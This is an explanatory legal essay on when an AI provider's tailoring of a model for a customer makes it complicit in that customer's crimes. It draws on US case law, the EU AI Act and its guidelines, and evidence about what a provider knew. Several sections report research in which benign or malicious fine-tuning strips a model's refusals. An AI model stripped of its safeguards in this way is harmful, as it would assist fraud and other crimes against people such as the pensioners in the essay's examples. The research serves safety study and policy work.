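# When tailoring an AI model makes its provider complicit in a customer's crimes

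## What tailoring a model means, and what makes someone an accomplice

Companies that build artificial intelligence models sell access to them, and many also adapt them for particular customers. Either service can help a criminal. Suppose a fraudster opens an ordinary account with a chatbot company, on the same terms as everyone else, and uses it to polish emails that trick pensioners out of their savings. Now suppose the company's engineers take several thousand of the fraudster's old emails and phone scripts, pick out the ones that got people to pay, and train a model to write more like them. The pensioners may lose the same amount in both cases, but in the second the engineers have done something for this customer that they did for nobody else, and they have almost certainly read the scripts. Whether that makes them or their employer guilty of the fraud is a question of complicity, the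 part of criminal law about people who help others commit crimes.

### Tailoring

Tailoring starts from a base model, also called a foundation model, which a company has trained on very broad data so that people can use it for many purposes. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model (its parameters, of which there may be trillions) until its output follows the patterns in the data. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers on criminal liability, stresses that even the builders of such a model are bad at predicting what it will produce, and treats this as some protection for them against criminal charges. Tailoring weakens that protection, because the usual reason to tailor a model is to make it do one job reliably.

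Tailoring means any work that fits a model to one customer or one use. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as a hospital's discharge letters or a fraudster's scripts. Engineers may also change the safeguards, which are the training that makes a model refuse certain requests, the filters that block dangerous questions or answers, and the monitoring that lets staff spot abuse. A virology laboratory, for instance, may have a good reason to want looser filters than the public gets. Integration connects a model to the customer's data, tools and software so that it can, for example, look up account holders and email them. Continuing support is the engineers' work after delivery, such as fixing faults, retraining the model when results slip and answering the customer's questions.

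Most tailoring is ordinary commercial work. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) argues that society needs firms that modify models built by others, because the builder of a base model seldom has the capacity or specialist knowledge to adapt it to every trade. The paper adds that a modification can raise the risk of harm by making the model more capable or by weakening its safety features. A company can do either without bad intentions. An improvement that a customer wants for a legitimate job may work just as well for a harmful one, so tailoring alone doesn't settle whether the company is guilty of anything.

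The provider is the company that supplies and tailors the model. (The EU's AI Act uses the word more narrowly and gives providers duties such as documenting a general-purpose model. Williams and colleagues read the Act as allowing a firm that fine-tunes another's model to become a provider itself, though EU officials expected this to happen to very few firms.) The customer is the person or body for whom the provider tailors the model. The user is whoever operates it, who may not be the customer. For example, an interior ministry may sign the contract while a police officer in a provincial town types in the names. Engineers can work with a customer's staff for months without meeting a user, which matters when a prosecutor later asks what the engineers knew.

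### Principals and accomplices

The principal is the person who commits the crime. An accomplice is guilty of the same crime because they helped or encouraged it. The fraudster who sends the emails and takes the money is a principal, and the open question is whether the engineers are accomplices.

American federal law has removed most of the practical difference between principals and accomplices. The U.S. Code's section on *Principals* (2011 edition) makes anyone who "aids, abets, counsels, commands, induces or procures" a federal offence punishable as a principal. Aiding and abetting is therefore not a separate crime, as *Particular Allegations*, an archived page of the U.S. Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors, explains. Prosecutors charge someone who helps with a wire fraud with wire fraud, and the helper faces the same maximum sentence as the person who committed it. Conspiracy,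 often charged alongside it, is a separate offence that requires an agreement to commit a crime.

Florida's prosecutors are now testing a similar state rule on an AI company. In April 2026 they opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI after reading ChatGPT's conversations with the man accused of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. The Florida Attorney General's Office's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), cites the state's law that anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime may be a principal to it if someone commits or attempts it. OpenAI's spokeswoman called the shooting a tragedy and denied that the company was responsible, Fortune (2026) reported. As far as prosecutors have said, the accused man used the same ChatGPT as everyone else, so the case is about general access. A tailored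 model would give prosecutors considerably more evidence to use against its provider.

Prosecutors must normally prove that any defendant committed a wrongful act with a guilty state of mind. An accomplice's wrongful act is the help they give. In *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc., et al. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), a case about gun makers, the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed the requirements for accomplices. An accomplice must take an affirmative step that furthers the crime and must intend to make the crime easier to commit. Failing to act is rarely enough unless the person had an independent duty to act. Fine-tuning easily meets the act requirement because the provider actively does it. Failing to notice a suspicious account looks like an omission, but switching off a filter for one customer while leaving it on for all the others looks much more like an act, even though the result is that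 the filter doesn't run.

Since *New York Central*, a 1909 case about railway rebates, American courts have held corporations criminally liable for what their employees do within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for the corporation's benefit. So an engineer and their employer can both face charges over the same piece of work.

### Purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

The usual terms for states of mind come from the *Model Penal Code*, a sample criminal code published in 1962 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. The code binds no court, but it has shaped the criminal law of most American states, according to Justia's online guide *The Mental State Requirement in Criminal Law Cases*. Its definitions of states of mind are its most influential part, according to the law review article *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022).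 The code defines four states of mind, and a shopkeeper who sells a ladder to a burglar can illustrate them all.

The shopkeeper acts with purpose if he sells the ladder because he wants the burglary to succeed. In the Code's words, the burglary is his "conscious object". For example, he might pick out a ladder that will reach the bedroom window because the burglar has promised him a share of the silver.

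Suppose instead that the shopkeeper gets no share of the silver. While paying, the buyer mentions that he means to break into the house across the road that night. The shopkeeper believes him, doesn't care whether the burglary succeeds, and charges the usual price. He acts with knowledge because he is aware of what the buyer will do with the ladder, whether or not he wants it done. Under the Code, a person knows that a result will follow when he is aware that it is practically certain. Awareness of a high probability is enough for knowledge of an existing fact, unless the person actually believes the contrary. Courts treat a shopkeeper who suspects the truth and deliberately avoids confirming it (wilful blindness) no more leniently than one who knows.

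Now the buyer doesn't mention his plans, but he comes in at closing time and asks whether the ladder will reach the upper windows across the road and whether it rattles. It occurs to the shopkeeper that the man may be a burglar, but he sells him the ladder anyway. The shopkeeper is reckless, because he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. If he hears the same questions and the possibility never occurs to him when it should have, he is negligent. In both cases the Code also requires that his conduct be a gross departure from what one could expect of a law-abiding or reasonable person. Criminal negligence is therefore harder to prove than the everyday carelessness for which people sue each other.

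The U.S. Supreme Court said in the gun case that an "ordinary merchant" is not liable for every criminal misuse of his goods merely because he knows that some fraction of buyers will misuse them. A shopkeeper who sells ladders, for example, does not become an accomplice by knowing that one or two have probably been used in burglaries. A company selling general access to a chatbot is in much the same position. But a provider that tailors a model deals with one buyer, often at length, and what it knows is more likely to be about that buyer.

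The shopkeeper who wants the burglary to happen is clearly an accomplice, but lawyers have long disagreed about the one who merely knows of it. According to Just Security, the usual American rule is that an accomplice must have the purpose of seeing the crime succeed. American judges have not all agreed, though, and courts in some other countries require less.

Recklessness and negligence matter more when prosecutors charge a company as the principal for harm its own product did. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire, alleging that executives knew of the flaw and left it alone to save money, but the jury acquitted. When a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the car company and charged the backup driver instead. Neither outcome bars such charges against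 an AI company, but accomplice liability is a greater risk for a provider that tailors a model for a criminal.

### Four kinds of responsibility

Calling an AI company responsible for a crime can mean at least four things. One is criminal guilt as an accomplice, which the state must prove beyond reasonable doubt and can punish with prison or a fine. Another is civil liability for somebody else's wrong. Victims who sue for money face a lower standard of proof, but they must still show that the company took part in the wrongdoing. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), victims of an ISIS attack sued social media companies whose platforms the group had used to recruit and raise funds. They lost because the Supreme Court required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" and found only that the companies had stood by.

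A company can also break a licensing rule, which forbids firms to send certain goods, software or technical help to certain places or people without government permission. A firm can break such a rule as soon as it ships, even if nobody is harmed. The required state of mind also differs. American export rules define "knowledge" more broadly than criminal lawyers usually do, but a criminal conviction for breaking them may require proof that the exporter knew the conduct was unlawful.

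The remaining kind is moral blame, which does not always accompany the others. The justices in the gun case accepted that an omission may be "in some sense blameworthy" and still not amount to aiding a crime. Conversely, an exporter who honestly misreads a complicated list may have broken the rules without doing anything a decent person would be ashamed of.

In a suit for negligence, defective products or public nuisance (harm to the community at large), the plaintiff must show that the provider was careless or sold something that was not safe enough, but need not show that it joined in anyone's crime. This difference decided the gun case. Mexico's underlying complaint was that the seven manufacturers had not taken reasonable care to keep their guns from the drug cartels. An American statute blocks most suits against gun makers over crimes that other people commit, with an exception where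 the maker has itself knowingly broken a law on gun sales, so Mexico had to recast carelessness as aiding and abetting. The Court unanimously rejected this claim. It had little doubt that some dealers were selling illegally and that the manufacturers knew it, and it accepted that the manufacturers could have done more to find and cut off those dealers, but it treated this as indifference, a lesser wrong than assistance. An AI provider that defeats a charge of complicity may therefore still lose a negligence suit over the same facts, unless a similar statute protects it. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced a bill to make such suits easier by classing AI systems as products, according to Hawley's office in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025).

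Florida has pursued OpenAI by several of these routes at once. Besides the criminal investigation, the state filed a civil suit in June 2026 accusing the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe while leaving internal warnings unaddressed, according to State AG Report's *AG Uthmeier Proposes Legislation to Make Tech Companies Liable*. In September the attorney general proposed a law that would make any company that owns, controls or distributes an AI product liable when the product plays a part in a crime. It would target firms with "practical control" over the product's design, training, deployment and safety settings, as reported in CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. He said his office was also looking into what executives had intended and how aware they had been, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots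 that contribute to crimes* (2026). If legislators adopted the proposal as he described it, control over the model could partly replace intent and awareness as a basis for liability, and a provider that tailors a model usually has every kind of control he listed.

### The order of the questions

The first question in a particular case is what the provider did and how much that added to the customer's power to do harm. A provider that gave no help is not an accomplice, and the type of tailoring also determines how much its engineers are likely to have seen. The second question is what the provider knew about the customer and the intended use, and when. The third is whether the courts in question require purpose or only knowledge, which matters only if the provider knew something, since a provider that knew nothing is not an accomplice under either rule. Where courts require purpose, the tailoring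 may itself be the best evidence of it, as it would be if a shopkeeper had cut a burglar's ladder to the height of the neighbour's window. Government customers need separate treatment because their abuses may be crimes under international law but legal at home.

Export controls and laws against tools made for crime should be checked in every case. A provider can violate either even if no jury would convict it as an accomplice, and it may do so before its customer has harmed anyone.

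## What each kind of tailoring adds to a customer's power to do harm

Anyone judging a case should start with a record of who trained the model and on whose data, which safeguards they changed, what they connected it to, and who runs it now. A provider that says it customised a model for a client could have spent an afternoon on the work or two years. The details in the record determine how much the customer gained, whether the provider could still have stopped the harm, and what its staff saw.

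### Standard access and self-service fine-tuning

With standard access, the customer gets what everybody else gets. The fraudster can use the model to polish emails, but the safeguards stay on. The provider runs the model on its own computers, can close the account, and can read the conversations if it stores them. Williams and colleagues report that many developers say they monitor for breaches of their terms.

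Some providers also sell fine-tuning as a self-service product, in which the customer uploads examples and the provider's computers do the training. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the provider charges for the training by volume of data, then hosts the model and charges the customer for using it. The customer gains a model that does one job more reliably. The provider keeps nearly all its control because the new model never leaves its computers. It can reject the data, test the model before the customer gets it, or shut the model down. The provider also holds a copy of the training data, though possibly nobody has read it. But screening can fail, and Williams and colleagues cite a study in which researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's service until it acted on harmful instructions.

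Even harmless training data can make a model refuse less, as researchers first reported in 2023. The most thorough recent test is *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), in which Cao, Lyu and colleagues simulated a provider fine-tuning a model on a customer's harmless data. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight openly available chat models, typically with 1,600 training examples each. They gave every version 288 harmful requests and had another AI model judge the answers. The share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least ten percentage points in 84 of the 138 versions.

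The kind of training data made a large difference. Datasets of general instructions and answers usually weakened refusals, and one of them did so in all 21 of the main runs that used it. One small Llama model complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before training on such data, 34% to 59% after light fine-tuning, and up to 84% after a fuller retraining. School maths problems and medical questions mostly changed refusal rates by only a few points, although the maths problems raised compliance by 23 to 35 points in one model. Results also differed by up to 26 points when the researchers repeated the same training on the same model with different random numbers.

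These figures measure how often a model complies, not how useful its answers are to a criminal. When asked how to rob a bank, one fine-tuned model suggested researching the bank's security measures, which most robbers would already think to do. The models were also small, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Still, a provider can clearly loosen a model's safeguards by accident while doing legitimate work for an honest customer. It can't tell from the data alone whether this has happened, so it needs to test each finished model. Cao and colleagues also found that, in every fine-tuned version, a simple statistical test on the model's internal state still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly. A provider that hosts the model might be able to use that signal to catch requests the model no longer refuses.

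A tiny amount of harmful training data can be enough to make a model answer harmful requests. *RefusalGuard* (2026) tested models after fine-tuning on ten harmful examples. After ordinary fine-tuning, 72% to 79% of attempts to get harmful answers from one model succeeded, while the safer method the paper proposes kept the rate near zero. If ten such examples sat among 10,000 harmless ones, a reviewer who checked 100 at random would miss all of them about nine times in ten, though the harmless examples might also dilute their effect. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found a similar weakness in models that process speech. Fine-tuning on specially selected but harmless recordings raised the success rate of harmful requests from single digits to as much as 87%.

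### Work by the provider's own engineers

When the provider's engineers do the fine-tuning, the customer also gets their skill. The engineers clean the data, decide what counts as a good answer, test the model and retrain it where it falls short. They can hardly do this without reading much of the customer's material, and the work leaves records of what the customer asked for.

OpenAI has measured roughly how much such skill can add in dangerous fields. Before the company released gpt-oss, a model anyone can download, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity, as they report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They used OpenAI's best in-house training methods and assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. The model improved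 substantially on many biology tests, partly because it had stopped refusing requests and partly because it had become more capable. It still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. Overall, it scored below o3, a model OpenAI already sold and had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields.

The researchers had expected only targeted gains because gpt-oss had already had extensive training. Both gpt-oss and o3 are now well behind the leading models, and the same effort on a current model would start with a much more capable system. A fraudster's project would also be far easier than a biologist's, since writing a persuasive letter to a pensioner takes no laboratory skill.

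### Loosening safeguards for one customer

A provider that loosens safeguards gives the customer access to abilities the model already had. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After malicious fine-tuning, it scored above the human experts. Wallace and colleagues also reported that they could cut refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero while preserving the model's general abilities.

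The provider's remaining control depends on which safeguard it loosened. It can switch a filter back on for one account in minutes, but a model trained to refuse less will go on refusing less until the provider retrains or withdraws it. If the provider turns off monitoring, it no longer watches how the customer uses the model and has less evidence if something goes wrong. It does at least see the customer's request for looser safeguards and any reason given. A marketing agency, unlike the virology laboratory, has no obvious reason to want looser biology filters.

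### Integration and continuing support

Integrating a model with a customer's systems can add more to the customer's power to do harm than any change to the model itself. A chatbot can draft a letter to a pensioner, but a model with access to a customer database and an email account can also pick out the pensioners who live alone, write to ten thousand of them, read the replies and follow up with the ones who sound worried. Williams and colleagues cite research on improving finished models with tools, better prompting and similar techniques. Most of the techniques raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and many by more than a twentyfold increase would have, at low cost. The OpenAI researchers trained gpt-oss to use a web browser because they had found earlier that browsing greatly improved results on tests of dangerous biology capabilities.

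The provider may keep hosting the model after integration, but the data and tools usually belong to the customer, so the provider can cut off access to the model but not to the database. Its engineers will have seen how the system works, including the columns in the database. If these include "lives alone" and "has paid before", the engineers have reason to suspect that the customer is using the system to choose fraud victims.

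Continuing support keeps the system working when circumstances change. Suppose the banks learn to recognise the fraudster's emails and start blocking them. The fraudster complains that "conversion has dropped", and an engineer retrains the model until the emails get through again. Without this help the scheme might have ended there. The provider still has control at this stage because it can stop at any time, and each repair is a new decision to help. It also sees the system's failures, and customers who report a fault tend to explain what they were trying to do.

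### Releasing the weights

Once a customer has downloaded a model's weights (its parameters), the provider can't monitor the model, restore its safeguards or take it back. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that malicious people could enhance a downloadable model's harmful capabilities. Williams and colleagues say that many controls that work for hosted models would be impractical for open ones.

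A provider that publishes weights for everyone gives up more control than any other provider, but it has little contact with any particular criminal, much like a shop that sells ladders to the public. A provider that tailors a model for one customer and hands over the weights gives the closest kind of help and keeps the weakest control afterwards, with little more to rely on than the customer's promise to behave well.

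### How much help the law requires

Courts measure help differently depending on the kind of case, and in American civil cases it must usually be substantial. The leading example is *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), which the Supreme Court relied on in the *Taamneh* case. Linda Hamilton lived with a burglar, Bernard Welch, and did the accounts and letters for his trade in stolen goods. When he killed a doctor during a break-in, a court held her liable to the victim's family, although she had not been there and had not planned any killing. The judges considered what kind of wrong she had helped with, how much help she gave, whether she was present, her relationship to Welch, her state of mind and how long she had helped. Several of these factors count against a provider as its involvement deepens. For example, engineers who support a customer for two years come to know it well and give it far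 more than the slight help a stranger gets from standard access.

International criminal courts have usually required help that has a "substantial effect" on the crime, in the words of the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia in *Furundžija* (1998). American criminal law generally requires less help but is stricter about the helper's state of mind. The Model Penal Code covers even someone who only attempts to aid the crime. Under any of these standards, fine-tuning a model on fraud scripts would probably be enough help if the model was then used to send fraudulent emails, and the dispute would be about what the engineers knew and wanted.

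None of these rules requires the help to be essential. In *State v. Tally* (1894), the Alabama Supreme Court considered a judge whose brothers-in-law were pursuing a man they meant to kill. A relative of the man had telegraphed a warning, and the judge wired the telegraph operator not to deliver it. Nobody could prove that the warning would have saved the man. The court held that the judge's help counted if it made the killing easier, even if the brothers would have killed him without it.

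A provider can be complicit even if the customer could have got the same thing elsewhere. It is often largely true that another company would have fine-tuned the model, or that the fraudster would have downloaded an open model and found a freelancer to fine-tune it. But suppose that two shops would each knowingly sell a burglar a ladder. If each shop's willingness excused the other, the burglar could buy from either without making anyone an accomplice. Courts avoid this result by looking at the help actually given.

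The objection has more force when a company or a regulator is deciding whether to release a model to everybody. Wallace and colleagues gave weight to "differential harm", meaning the extra ability that gpt-oss would give malicious people beyond what existing models offered. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the same level, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. The researchers hadn't put the rival models through the same malicious fine-tuning, so they probably underestimated the rivals and overestimated what gpt-oss added. Comparing a model with what is already available is a sensible way to decide about a general release, when nobody knows who the users will be, but it is a poor excuse for helping a particular customer whose plans the provider knows.

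Tailored work is also harder to replace than the objection suggests. The attacker in OpenAI's study needed expertise, data, infrastructure and perhaps millions of dollars, and a customer with all of these would have less reason to hire a provider. If the tailoring was trivial, such as teaching the model a letterhead, the provider can fairly say it added almost nothing to the crime. One way to check this is to give the tailored model and the original the same harmful task. Hacker and Holweg recommend testing both versions in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, because if a firm has kept the original, investigators can check whether a harmful output comes from it or from the later changes.

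### When a modifier takes on a provider's duties in the EU

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to firms that build on them, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as having "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't specify how much a firm must modify somebody else's model before it takes on these duties.

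Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 arithmetic operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. Fine-tuning usually uses less than 1% as much computation as the original training, according to research that Williams and colleagues cite, so most tailoring falls short of the threshold by a factor of thirty or more.

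A firm that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them, unless the original model had systemic risk, in which case it takes on the full safety duties and must notify the European Commission. The threshold applies to outsiders, because the Commission treats later training by the original provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model. A provider that fine-tunes its own model for a customer therefore keeps the duties it had. Self-service fine-tuning is less clear, because the customer supplies the data and the provider runs the training. The guidelines call for case-by-case assessment, with control of the weights as an important factor. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm note, points out that the guidelines also don't settle whether several smaller modifications add up towards the one-third threshold.

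The one-third figure appears to have remained in place through 2026. The EU's first major revision of the Act, the Digital Omnibus, delayed some duties, simplified others for smaller organisations and widened the restrictions on harmful uses such as sexual deepfakes, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. The figure is in the Commission's guidelines, not the Act, and the Commission has said that its approach may change as the technology does. The guidelines don't bind courts, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

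Under a separate rule, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, becomes its provider. According to *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), retraining doesn't count as a substantial modification if the original provider planned for it in the system's first official assessment. Changing a system's purpose can also make someone a provider, even without any training. In Hacker and Holweg's example, a personnel department becomes the provider of a high-risk system by using ChatGPT for a first screening of a few candidates. Integration work can therefore create duties that fine-tuning would not, although *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* reports that duties such as declaring a high-risk system's expected accuracy will apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

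The computation threshold is a poor guide to danger and an even worse guide to complicity. Training a model on ten harmful examples takes almost no computation. Under the threshold, one firm could take on a list of duties for teaching a model Estonian with a third of the original computation, while another could remove every safeguard for a fraudster and take on none. Researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, have looked instead at measuring how far a model's behaviour changes, but found it hard to say how much change should make it a new model.

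Hacker and Holweg propose keeping a computation threshold and adding a review of whether the modification creates or increases risks. They argue that if a firm that fine-tuned a model on hate speech were not a provider, nobody would have to assess the result, because the original developer had no part in the change. Under their proposal, whoever counts as a new provider under the Act would also count as the manufacturer under EU product liability law, and could have to pay for harm caused by a defect. According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), they treat connecting a model to a set of documents or minor fine-tuning as insubstantial modifications, and major fine-tuning or disabling safeguards as substantial ones.

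Williams and colleagues would start with the original developers, who can vet customers, monitor use and restrict modifications, and would add duties for modifiers later if these measures prove insufficient. They would then ask whether the rules already cover the original model, whether the modifier intentionally or knowingly altered its safeguards in a significant way and, if not, whether the modifier had other reasons to believe that the change could create unacceptable risk. A modifier who met this test would have to register and show that the risk was acceptable. The test is much closer to the concerns of criminal law than a count of arithmetic operations, because it depends partly on what the modifier knew. It would also cover a firm that removes safeguards with little computation.

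Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, argues that courts and legislators should stop treating fine-tuning as an ordinary use of a model, because it changes what the model can do and how it behaves. Zhang thinks responsibility should depend on who controls those changes, so a provider whose engineers choose the data and run the training would bear more of it than one that rents out the tools. Zhang would also require firms that fine-tune models to disclose the risks and keep records of the work, and would hold them responsible for new abilities they should have foreseen.

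## What the provider knew, and how that is shown

Prosecutors and victims must show what the provider's staff knew, no matter how closely the provider worked with the customer. The outcome can depend on how specific that knowledge was.

### Some customers, this customer, this crime

Every large provider knows that some of its customers will misuse its models, and many have put it in writing. Before a model is released, researchers "red-team" it by trying to provoke harmful answers so that they can fix the causes. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) recounts that OpenAI's safety team got early versions of GPT-4 to give step-by-step instructions for laundering money undetected. Terms of use that forbid fraud also show that a provider foresaw fraud, which can matter in German law, but all of this is evidence only of what the provider knew about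 its customers in general.

A provider may also know that a particular customer is a criminal, or know about the crime itself, for instance that the customer will use this model to talk pensioners out of their savings. It can know about the criminal without knowing about a crime, because criminals do lawful things too. *Reading Minds* (Mentzer, 2025), a law review article on terrorism lawsuits, gives the example of Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps, whose companies built a railway and a dam while the Corps funded and trained armed groups abroad. Similarly, a fraudster who also owns a car wash might want a model to take bookings. A provider that built it would not have helped with a fraud, even if it knew about his frauds.

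American terrorism law treats these two kinds of knowledge differently. Anyone who knowingly gives material support to a listed terrorist group commits a crime, even if the support has nothing to do with an attack. A victim who sues a helper for aiding an attack has to show more. At the Supreme Court hearing in *Taamneh*, the social media case, Justice Elena Kagan said that a person who helped Hamas build hospitals would be liable for material support but not for aiding an attack.

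*Taamneh* arose after a gunman trained by ISIS murdered 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. Relatives of one victim argued that Twitter, Google and Facebook had known for years from press coverage, complaints and congressional hearings that ISIS was using their platforms. A federal appeals court thought this was enough to make the companies' help "knowing", because they had known about ISIS and refused to take meaningful steps against it.

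The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that a defendant must be generally aware of playing a part in the wrongdoing and must also knowingly give substantial help to the act that injured the victim. According to Mentzer, the justices faulted the appeals court for treating the second requirement as a "carbon copy" of the first. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which filed a brief in the case, summarises the ruling as saying that the platforms were not liable unless they knowingly assisted the specific attack.

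The justices found it harder to say whether a company should be liable when it knows about one customer's crimes. Kagan asked about a bank that knew Osama bin Laden had opened an account and was using it for terrorism, and the government's lawyer, Edwin Kneedler, agreed that the bank could be liable. Justice Samuel Alito then asked whether a telephone company would be liable if it had been told a gangster was doing mob business on his phone. "Perhaps not. Probably not," Kneedler replied, adding that it depended. Mentzer thinks the Court's opinion never settled how much a helper has to know.

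As Tomaszewski notes for the Charity & Security Network, the Court observed in its opinion that courts have often let knowledge and assistance work "in tandem", so that weaker proof of one requires stronger proof of the other. Tailoring is substantial help, so by this reasoning a victim could win with weaker proof of what the provider knew.

Even precise knowledge of a customer's wrongdoing may not make a provider liable if it supplies only standard access. In *Cox v. Sony* (2026), record companies sued an internet provider over its subscribers' music piracy. Cox had received more than 163,000 notices in two years, according to Jones Day's *ISPs Off the Hook* (2026), and the notices identified the internet addresses involved, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). The Supreme Court still threw out a billion-dollar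 verdict, because Cox had merely known about the infringement and kept serving the subscribers. The ruling concerns copyright, and under it a company can still be liable if it encourages infringement or supplies a service tailored to it.

### What tailoring reveals

With standard access, a provider knows little about a customer beyond a name, a payment card and whatever its staff choose to read in the usage records. Anderson, in a law journal note on copyright and generative AI, warns that a continuing relationship with users may expose developers to liability for what the users do. Tailoring creates that kind of relationship and produces many written records of it.

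The written evidence usually starts with a statement of work, the part of a contract that lists what the engineers must deliver. A fraudster won't state the crime there, but he has to describe the job, so he might ask for emails that get more people over 75 to make a transfer within 48 hours.

The training examples are the next kind of evidence, since the engineers need to read at least some of them to clean them up. But the examples can mislead, because a bank that wants a model to catch scams would send in much the same emails as a scammer who wants a model to write them. The reward criteria would differ. These are the rules the engineers use to score the model's answers during training, so that it produces more answers that score well. The bank's criteria give points for recognising a scam, and the scammer's give points for an email that gets a reply with card details in it. Engineers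 can't write such rules without understanding what the customer wants, so a provider would struggle to explain them away.

A test set is a group of examples that the engineers hold back to check the finished model, and it shows what the customer counts as success. It is hard to find an innocent explanation for a test set of 200 replies from suspicious pensioners, each paired with an answer meant to calm them down. Support tickets, the customer's written requests for help, are useful because they are dated and describe real use ("their bank keeps phoning them before they pay"). Logs, which record what users typed and what the model answered, are the most direct evidence of the crime and may contain the victims' names.

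A provider may store millions of log entries that nobody has opened, so having a record does not prove that the provider knew what it contained. Prosecutors would need to show that an employee read the incriminating entries, perhaps from file-access records or from a message asking a colleague whether the customer is legitimate. A careful criminal can also send the provider only harmless examples and keep the real scripts for later, in which case the engineers may honestly believe that they are building a marketing tool.

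### Wilful blindness

During the *Taamneh* hearing, Justice Clarence Thomas imagined lending a gun to a friend who was a mugger, a murderer and a burglar, "not knowing and not wanting to know" what he would do with it. Twitter's lawyer thought this would not be aiding and abetting, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. Courts have a doctrine for people who don't want to know, called willful blindness, which the Supreme Court defined in a dispute over deep fryers.

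The case was *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), available in full online from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, wanted to make a fryer for the American brand Sunbeam. It bought a successful fryer made by the French company SEB, copied everything but the cosmetic features, and hired a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any American patents. It didn't tell him about the copying. The lawyer missed SEB's patent and cleared the design. When SEB sued, Pentalpha said it hadn't known of the patent.

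The Court held that Pentalpha could be liable only if it knew that the sales infringed a patent, but that wilful blindness would count as knowledge. A defendant is wilfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately acts to avoid learning of it. The justices meant this test to require more than recklessness or negligence. They rejected the lower court's test of deliberate indifference to a known risk because it covered people who had made no active effort to stay ignorant.

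Pentalpha met both conditions. Its president held many American patents and knew that fryers made for sale abroad usually carry no American patent markings. The Court could think of no reason for withholding information from the lawyer except to "manufacture a claim of plausible deniability". An AI provider would do much the same if a manager who strongly suspected a customer of fraud hired an outside firm to vet the customer and withheld the training scripts from the firm.

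Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented, arguing that wilful blindness is not knowledge, since a person can think something highly probable and still conclude that it isn't so. He also doubted that the two are always equally blameworthy, and suggested that the reason for staying blind might matter. The majority's view has been more influential. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* noted that the decision may set the standard for every federal crime that requires knowledge.

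Under the Model Penal Code and American export rules, being aware of a high probability that something is true can count as knowing it, even if the person did not deliberately avoid finding out.

### How probable is "highly probable"?

The Court gave no percentage, but a calculation shows how much evidence a provider would need. Suppose a provider tailors models for 10,000 customers, of whom 100 are malicious and 9,900 are honest. Suppose also that a certain warning sign, such as example letters telling the recipient not to discuss an offer with family, appears with 60% of the malicious customers and 3% of the honest ones. The sign is 20 times as likely with a malicious customer as with an honest one, which seems like strong evidence of malice.

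The sign will appear in 60 malicious customers and 297 honest ones, so a customer who shows it has a 60 in 357 chance, or about 17%, of being malicious. Honest customers so outnumber malicious ones that more of them show the sign, even though it is much rarer among them. A second sign of the same strength might be payment through an unrelated company. If the two signs are independent, meaning that within each group a customer who shows one is no more likely to show the other, then 60% of the 60 malicious customers will show both, but only 3% of the 297 honest ones will.

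| What the provider has seen | Malicious customers | Honest customers | Chance that the customer is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual looked for | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| One sign | 60 | 297 | 17% |
| Two independent signs | 36 | about 9 | 80% |
| Three independent signs | about 22 | fewer than 1 | 99% |
| Two signs that often have the same innocent cause | 36 | 99 | 27% |

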